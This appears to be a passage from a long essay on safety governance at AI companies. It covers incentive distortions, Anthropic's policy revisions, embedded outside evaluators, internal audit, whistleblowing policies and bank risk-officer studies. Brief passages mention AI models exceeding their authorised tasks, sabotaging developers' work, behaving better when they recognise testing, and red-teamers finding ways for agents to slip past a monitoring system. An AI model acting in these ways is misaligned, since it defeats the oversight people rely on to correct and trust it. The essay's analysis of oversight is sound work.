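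Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the principal can measure one of the tasks well. An officer on a fixed salary might work less, but in the example the bonus would be better only if the officer worked less than two hours. Two hours divided well, with 24 minutes on the listed tests and the rest on the search, are worth 6.3, the same as ten hours of listed tests.

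They also suggested dividing jobs according to how easily a principal can measure the tasks. An AI company could give the listed tests to one team with firm deadlines, and have other staff look for new dangers on a fixed salary with no quota. This works less well if the second team needs the first team's results, or if the company cuts the second team's budget because its work is hard to measure.

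### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 China's central government introduced a programme that gave each province separate ceilings on deaths from different kinds of accident. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceilings.

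If officials report honestly, death totals should fall just below a ceiling about as often as just above it, because nobody can control accidents that precisely. If a province expects 500 deaths and its ceiling is also 500, luck will often move the total by twenty in either direction. But in every category of accident, Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling, with far fewer reports just above it than just below. This is hard to explain unless some officials adjusted their figures.

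Reported deaths also fell over time, and they fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives of their own. City officials could have lowered the reported number by inspecting more mines and roads, or by hiding more deaths. The break at the ceiling is good evidence of false reports near it, but it doesn't show how many lives the programme saved.

Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials who were safely under the limit exaggerated deaths to get an easier target, since a province's deaths in one year helped to predict its ceiling for the next. They found no sign of this. An AI safety team that publishes its own goals faces the same temptation, because it can expect a harder goal if it reaches one early.

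### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the British government gave hospital trusts in England, the public bodies that run hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked being fired. Ambulance trusts later received ratings too. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reviewed the official figures together with the findings of auditors and inspectors. The review was not an experiment, so other changes in the health service, including increased funding, may explain some of its results.

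Some of the reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments. Ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some had managed only about 40 per cent, but after the target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst trust reported almost 70 per cent.

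Part of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false. Inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also had some freedom to decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent, so a trust could raise its score by reclassifying a call it expected to reach late. But false figures in a third of the trusts do not explain the gains in the others, and many patients probably did get an ambulance sooner.

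At one eye hospital, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's figures for new patients could have been entirely accurate, but staff records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and that was probably an underestimate. This is close to the example with the 10 hours, because only new appointments were measured.

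Checking only the accuracy of the figures would have exposed the ambulance trusts but not the eye hospital, because finding neglected work requires looking at activities outside the target. Bevan and Hood recommended better auditing and less predictable assessment, so that managers could not prepare for exactly what the government was about to measure.

AI companies face versions of both problems. A company could remove the hardest tests and then report that a filter passed 98 per cent of the rest, which would resemble the altered response times. Or it could report an accurate 98 per cent, but from tests run by staff who had no time to try anything new. In the Thursday case, the testers found the hole only because somebody let them try attacks that the filter's designers had not expected.

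### Anthropic's change from fixed tests to a reasoned case

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, relied on evaluations that the company specified and the board approved in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It gave three reasons: a test written in advance might miss new risks, it might be triggered well before a model was dangerous, and the company's best tests were changing so often that asking the board to approve each one had become impractical.

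Anthropic had already found that testing on time could conflict with testing carefully. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Its teams had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's full abilities. Even so, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts.

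A principal could easily check whether the testers met the deadline, but not how hard they had tried. The company concluded that testing every three months had made its teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months. This was a sensible response to a multitask problem, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer who misses a deadline and then helps to double the interval has a good reason.

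The reasoned case has a similar weakness. A director with no technical training can see whether a model passed a named test. To judge an argument that the model is "sufficiently far" from danger, the director has to rely on experts, most of whom work for the company. However, a fixed test would not help the officer if the testers got through the filter by a route the test did not cover. A reasoned case would have to account for the new finding.

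In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, though its policy did not require one. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, including the threshold.

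### The threshold for automated research

The current threshold concerns AI systems that could speed up AI research so much that other dangers would develop very quickly. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if the pace of AI progress at least doubles, plausibly because AI has taken over much of the research, and in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

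"Double" here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power for a model triples and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the pace, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Twice as much work from each researcher would not necessarily produce anywhere near that.

This distinction led to the April 2026 revision. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI as a whole and wrote that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic also called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

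The July revision addressed a harder case. Suppose that AI progresses ninefold this year, as it did before, but would have progressed only threefold without help from AI systems, perhaps because the supply of new chips has slowed. AI systems have then doubled the pace of progress, but nobody sees any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue if the other factors keep slowing.

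The reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out a risk. If the supply of chips recovered, the hidden acceleration could appear suddenly, after a year of warning that did not count toward the threshold. Anthropic would also be relying heavily on AI systems for its research, which creates a risk of sabotage even when progress is steady. It partly addresses this by treating sabotage as a separate danger with its own threshold. It also concedes that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

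A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". For such a model, Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Report if it has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic has withdrawn its general pledge to pause, and its remaining promises to delay work also depend mostly on highly capable models. Anthropic can postpone both obligations by narrowing the threshold's definition.

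These changes are the strongest grounds for objecting that the people being tested are rewriting the test. The chief executive and the RSO proposed them while the company was developing the models in question. The board's vote is a real check, but directors would have to understand the difference between 9 and 81 to know what they were voting on. The public learned of each change on or before the day it took effect.

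Some of Anthropic's revisions have made its policy stricter. In April 2026 it also gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it began requiring itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. Anthropic also says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and an officer who kept using a definition known to be confused would not make anyone safer. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by assessing its latest model under both the old and new wording. If the model did not reach the threshold under either, the revision would look harmless.

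### Roadmap goals

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that the company describes as "not hard commitments". It shares the roadmap with the board, the trustees and all full-time employees, and its Risk Reports must discuss changes to the goals and any goals it missed. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it.

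Performance tests set from above are meant to make departments cooperate on safety work that might otherwise lose out to product work. An officer who needs engineers to repair a filter can tell the engineers' manager that the company has publicly promised the repair by a certain date. That may be more useful than a formal power the officer rarely dares to use.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals: launching a group of ambitious research projects on security, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Goals like these are easy to check, but a company can meet them with projects that fail or a report that nobody uses. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects, from which outsiders should learn more.

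Another of Anthropic's plans sets a much better test. The company wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, who are paid for the weaknesses they discover. Staff could not meet that goal by holding more meetings, because the outsiders would keep finding weaknesses they had missed. Anthropic still judges whether it has succeeded, and a sceptical reader might want to see the lists of weaknesses that each group found.

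### Two tests that limited a release

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led the company to withhold one of the model's most valuable abilities from most customers. Two days after announcing the rating, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited group of organisations, with a wider release to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

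OpenAI went further with its next model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. An AI agent with this fault, when asked to fix one program, might also alter another that its user never mentioned.

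OpenAI's 2025 framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities. These levels don't cover whether a model stays within an authorised task. If the company had looked only at its capability thresholds, it might have released the model, which supports Anthropic's argument that a fixed list of tests can miss a new danger. But the decision also depended on somebody being willing to act on a result when no published threshold required a halt.

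It is not publicly clear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the framework, the Critical rating should have come from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the decision to proceed with restrictions from Sam Altman or his designate. But OpenAI presented the rating as the company's conclusion. Altman might have chosen to shelve the model on the SAG's advice, or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might have insisted on it.

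Like the pause in training that August, the two cases would be much better evidence of a safety officer's power if the SAG or the SSC had overcome Altman's resistance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic ran and scored most of these tests themselves. Outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company, and the danger depends partly on details of procedure that outsiders never see, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, much as the English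 hospital managers could prepare for inspections.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work under this arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

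METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it finds such a request justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But banks cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors, whereas Anthropic agreed to this arrangement voluntarily.

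METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can still publish without permission. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them. Requiring consent might be reasonable for a report describing how to make a pathogen, but it also lets Anthropic suppress an embarrassing result.

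OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

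Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it makes the company look bad.

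| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Amodei promised permanent access | Four months |
| Access to systems | Broadly comparable to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
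| Publication | No prior approval, with a few kinds of redaction | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

The limits on access to staff would matter most to the officer in the Thursday case. At Anthropic, the officer could show the memo to somebody from METR the same afternoon. At OpenAI, an officer not on the approved list could still approach Apollo, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. Few employees would want to criticise the chief executive if the company had to be involved first.

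Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, he notes, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

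By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. Apollo can at least explain this in public, because it insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who know what Apollo could not examine are less likely to mistake "we found no sabotage" for a clean result.

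Under the companies' announced terms, outside evaluators investigate and publish, but even with good access they don't control a release, which remains management's decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. If it passed, a company could no longer end the arrangement after a bad report, though it might still be free to ignore the report.

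### The planned standards body

If each company writes its own tests, a company with strict tests may lose customers to one with lenient tests. A shared standard would reduce that problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a body to set one. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

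The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The brokers' authority, by contrast, works under a federal agency and can fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. A safety officer could cite SAFA's standards in an argument with the chief executive, but the standards would have little force if the only penalty were the disapproval of two competitors.

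The companies had first sought a framework with the government. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

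SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises and certify auditors. With a common definition of a dangerous capability, Anthropic could no longer revise its automated-research threshold on its own, at least under the common standard. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does so for the government, but some members of the working group doubted that the center had enough resources.

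Candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Both know the subject extremely well. But Barnes would advise a body that certifies auditors while her organisation audits two of its founders, and Christiano would help set standards for a company he oversees.

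No launch seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, so a company that delayed a release to meet SAFA's standard could still lose ground to a rival that did not take part.

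## Internal control rules and the evidence that they work

Even with a shared standard for what AI companies should promise, each company would still have to check whether its own staff keep those promises. Companies do this through internal control, the written rules and checks meant to ensure that decisions follow their policies. Suppose the company in the Thursday case has a rule against releasing a model with a known hole in its filter. Someone has to check whether the chief executive obeyed the rule on Monday and report the result to someone with power over the chief executive.

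Most large banks organise these checks in much the same way. Researchers have studied whether banks with stronger checks took fewer dangerous risks, but nobody seems to have studied this at AI companies.

### Builders, challengers and auditors

Banks mostly use the three lines model, which sorts people by their relation to a risk. The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product, make the decisions and manage the resulting risks. The second line, which often includes a chief risk officer, advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which does neither job and reports to the board on how well the other two lines do theirs. The first two lines belong to management, but internal auditors are meant to be independent of it so that the directors do not have to rely on the chief executive's account.

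In the Thursday case, the engineers, the product team and the chief executive are builders, while the testers and the safety officer are challengers. An internal auditor would check whether the testers could report what they found, whether the chief executive answered the objection and whether the directors heard about it. The auditor would not test the filter or vote on the release.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started recommending it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model. In a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure for financial institutions was 96 per cent. In 2022, he wrote that the big technology companies seemed to have internal auditors but not the full model, and he found no public evidence that smaller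 AI laboratories used the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) fits the model fairly well as a challenger, because it makes recommendations and leadership decides. It also has a weakness that critics of the model have found in banks, where staff who are supposed to challenge risky decisions are often too close to the people making the profits. For instance, leadership chooses the SAG's members.

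Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is harder to classify. The RSO checks contracts against the policy, as a challenger would, but also approves releases with the chief executive, and making that decision puts the RSO among the builders. The RSO also receives reports of breaches, a task Schuett would give partly to internal auditors. Jared Kaplan was still the RSO in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by a group that campaigns for better protection of whistleblowers at AI companies. He was also chief science officer. Schuett puts the executive in charge of research at the top of the first line, so Kaplan led research that created the risks, challenged it and approved the results.

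An officer who approves a release has a stake in that decision. Suppose the RSO approves a model in June, and in August a tester reports that its filter never worked properly. To agree with the tester, the RSO would have to admit a mistake. An officer who had only given advice in June could judge the new evidence more freely, especially if the advice had been to wait.

Removing the RSO's power of approval would leave Anthropic with an adviser whom the chief executive could overrule, as at OpenAI. The three lines model does not require this change. Its first two lines both belong to management, and a bank may let its risk officer block a large loan. Someone else does need to examine how an officer uses a veto, but Anthropic's policy does not assign that job to anyone inside the company who is independent of management.

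### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should create an internal audit team because the risks from their models are hard to manage. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably, and testers may miss them. Once a company has released a model, it struggles to prevent harm. Even experts find the risks hard to assess, and the leading developers did not seem to follow other industries' best practices for managing them.

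He expects three benefits from internal audit. Auditors could find practices that do not work, such as a test that engineers pass by training the model on the test questions. They could give the board a more accurate view of the risk and how well the company manages it. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer might well prefer to take a complaint about the RSO's approval to an auditor, who had no part in it and does not work for anyone who did.

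Schuett also concedes that internal audit has three limits. It adds friction, because testers who spend a day explaining their work to an auditor lose a day of testing. Senior management can capture the auditors. A chief executive who influences the head of audit's budget or next job may get a mild report without asking for one. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor trained in accounting could confirm that 20 testers attacked a filter for a week without realising that they all tried the same kind of attack.

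The last two limits make it hard to recruit the right person. The people who understand AI testing best often work for an AI company, used to work for one, or want to. An outsider from a bank would be more independent but might not know what to ask.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. In his earlier article, Schuett found no high-quality study of it, only studies of internal audit. One surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but auditing a unit may simply make its managers feel safer. Other studies link internal audit to better fraud prevention. That result may not carry over to AI safety, because an auditor can compare a suspicious payment with a bank statement, but no such record shows how dangerous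 a model is.

Few AI developers had committed to internal audit when Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks in 2025. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for it.

### How to set up an audit team

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues outlined what such a team could look like and divided its possible audits into three kinds. A model audit checks whether the tests and filters work on the model itself. A system audit covers the equipment and procedures around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit covers decisions, including who can approve a release, how objections reach the top of the organization and who can override a control.

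Model audits are rated high for cost, for delay to releases and for how fast their results go out of date, because attackers keep finding new methods. System audits are rated medium on all three, and governance audits low. Model audits provide the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cannot show whether a thief could steal the model.

A governance audit looks like the best place to start, because it is cheap and covers what outside testers mostly leave out. But it could easily become a check of documents. An auditor who confirms that the company has a procedure for objections learns very little about whether the company follows it. To learn more, the auditor would have to pick several past releases, find the objections to each and trace what happened to them.

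That takes access, which Gomez and colleagues divide into four levels. In the Thursday case they would reveal different things:

- Structural information, such as the organisation chart, would show that the officer may object.
- Procedural information, such as internal reports, would show that the officer did.
- Operational information, including interviews with staff, might reveal that the chief executive asked the officer to withdraw the objection.
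- Technical information, such as logs and code, would show whether anybody repaired the filter before Monday.

Giving auditors more access increases what a careless or dishonest one could leak. To limit this risk, the researchers suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, letting them read sensitive material only in a secure room, or limiting how long they have it. They also favour having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists. The employee can read material the company would never send to an outside firm, and the specialists have less to fear from the chief executive than the employee does.

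By one estimate, major model releases come roughly 110 days apart. A team that audits once a year would look at three releases together, some of them months old. Quarterly audits would keep up but take more of the testers' time. A company could audit its decision procedures once a year and do a quick extra review whenever the chief executive overrules a safety officer. Overrulings should be rare enough to keep the extra work manageable, and frequent ones would be important information for the board.

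### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but does not specify who conducts them or whether the board sees the results. Its rules are much more detailed on reports from staff:

1. An employee can report a possible breach anonymously or by name. The choice of recipients includes the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director.
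2. Anthropic investigates promptly, corrects the problem if the report proves right, and documents the report and its findings.
3. The board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that the company rejected. If a report proves right and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic tells the board promptly and may tell the public.

The company also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it.

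Telling the board about rejected reports is a useful rule because otherwise the people who rejected them would also decide whether the directors heard about them. If four engineers complain about the same filter in one quarter and the company rejects every complaint, the rule lets a director ask why.

The rules on who receives complaints are weaker. An executive who does not report to the RSO may still report to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports with the RSO. The director who hears complaints about the RSO does not have to be independent of management. Under the version of the reporting policy that AIWI described in December 2025, those complaints went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with Kaplan and others. She sits on the board, so she would also satisfy the current rule, though an engineer might reasonably want to take a complaint about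 Kaplan to someone other than his co-founder.

In March 2026 Anthropic announced that it had revised its reporting policy the month before, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help an engineer who knows that a filter has a hole but not whether the hole violates a rule, because asking a question is easier than accusing a superior.

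The channel covers only breaches of the RSP. According to AIWI, other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. The narrow scope matters more now that the RSP contains fewer firm rules, because an employee who believes that a release is reckless, but that the RSO was entitled to approve it, has no breach to report.

### Letting employees read the full Risk Report

Many employees can check a Risk Report against what they know. Anthropic gives at least 200 of them the unredacted version and gives all regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted one. A tester who found a flaw in a filter can see whether the report mentions it. A chief executive would find it much harder to hide that flaw from 200 employees than from two or three directors who had never seen the filter.

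Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received the complete report. Anthropic restricted it because the company was growing and some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. That is a fair reason, since a report may describe exactly how to defeat a safeguard. But the 200 people who now receive the complete report are less than 4 per cent of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, and the policy does not specify who chooses them. The check would be much stronger if they came from the teams that did the tests than if they were all managers.

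These readers can also object that the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if the report covers a highly capable model and at least one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust agrees with the objection. The chief executive therefore cannot prevent a review by disagreeing if one of the others agrees.

### Reviewing the procedure and reviewing the argument

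About once a year, outside reviewers examine Anthropic's procedures but do not judge the outcomes. For a Risk Report, they could confirm that staff criticised the draft and that the board received the criticism, without having to decide whether the criticism was right and the chief executive was wrong to ignore it.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review under the current policy. It published an account of its shortfalls in October 2024, after the policy's first year. Besides the late and incomplete evaluations, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced some of its tests of how well a model works alone without first changing the policy, although the policy arguably required that change. Its tests in one area were also not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

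Publishing the list was unusually candid. But for three of the four problems, Anthropic's remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. For the fourth, the missing testing techniques, it described only a change in practice, which was to track such gaps systematically. The policy changes may all have been sensible, since a first attempt at a policy will contain some bad rules. Still, a company that can rewrite a rule after breaking it will find it easy to pass its next procedural review.

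Outside reviews of the Risk Reports are more demanding. METR piloted one on a 2025 report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work. METR received the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team and answers from key employees, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic made corrections before publication. This is modest evidence that a review can change a company's risk assessment, though this review did not change any decision about the models.

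*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later review by METR, was less favourable. It covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

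METR's criticism shows how much a review of procedure can miss, though it does not prove that the model was dangerous. Even if experts drafted the report, colleagues criticised it, and the chief executive and the RSO approved it, all in the right order, its central argument could still be weak.

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, and published the results on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews at that point come too late to affect the original decision. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO approve the report first. Reviewers then get it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have the review finished before the directors and trustees look at the report. A director could then read METR's objections to the survey before deciding whether to challenge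 the approval.

Outsiders have tested a control at OpenAI more directly. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own AI agents. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities. Such weaknesses matter because a rule that staff must stop work after an alarm is of little use if an agent can avoid setting the alarm off. Gomez and colleagues would call this test a system audit, and reading OpenAI's policies would not have revealed the same weaknesses.

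### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

In October 2024, after a year of scandals, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 without comparable pressure. At that time, four of the six large companies that AIWI tracked (Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral) had published nothing or only fragments.

Secrecy also makes the protection hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, checked whether policies protect staff who report particular kinds of misconduct. Five companies scored zero on protecting staff who report that the company broke its own safety commitments. Six scored zero on protecting those who report that it deliberately deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety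 results. Some of these companies may have good policies that they don't publish, but an engineer considering a job there can't check them.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's whistleblowing channels because they ran through the company's legal team. A lawyer who receives an engineer's complaint may later have to defend the company against it, so the engineer has reason to be careful about what to reveal. Most OpenAI employees could also lose their jobs and very valuable future payouts at short notice.

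OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI and a group of experts had sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the old version, so they were partly judging the response to their own advice. They describe their assessment as preliminary. A longer policy would remove the conflict of interest only if somebody outside the legal team can receive a report and keep responsibility for it.

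OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of misconduct than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's has firm rules about who receives a report and what the board learns. The engineer in the Thursday case would probably do better under Anthropic's policy if the release clearly broke the RSP, and under OpenAI's if it broke some other rule or law.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic has gone a little further than OpenAI by promising to monitor its reporting system and giving METR some information about how it is used. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. The number alone would be hard to interpret, since zero reports could mean that nobody broke a rule or that nobody dared to complain. A high share of anonymous reports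 would suggest that people were afraid to give their names.

Staff have some reason to fear raising concerns internally, because an employer can retaliate only against critics it knows about. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 2021, 75 per cent of the people behind successful reports to the Commission had first gone to their employer, while 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These percentages describe different groups. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others, but the real ratio could be quite different.

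### Banks with strong risk officers

A company could have all these rules and be no safer. Banks are the best available test, because many had risk officers before the financial crisis and some lost far more than others.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied about seventy of the largest American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

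Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the size of a bank's losses when things go very badly. They calculated it as the average fall in the bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, about a dozen days a year. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

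Comparing the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's is a clever way to measure the officer's influence. A bank can grant the title without giving the officer any influence, but if it pays the officer nearly as much as its chief executive, it probably listens to them. The comparison might also reflect the chief executive's own caution. A cautious chief executive may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, and would have avoided the loans even without the officer.

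### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reports to. They studied several hundred American banks, but they had to collect the information about risk officers by hand and did so for a much smaller group. They measured each bank's share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) during the 2007–2008 crisis.

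Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most banks in the first group still lost money for their shareholders. More general signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were even linked to worse results.

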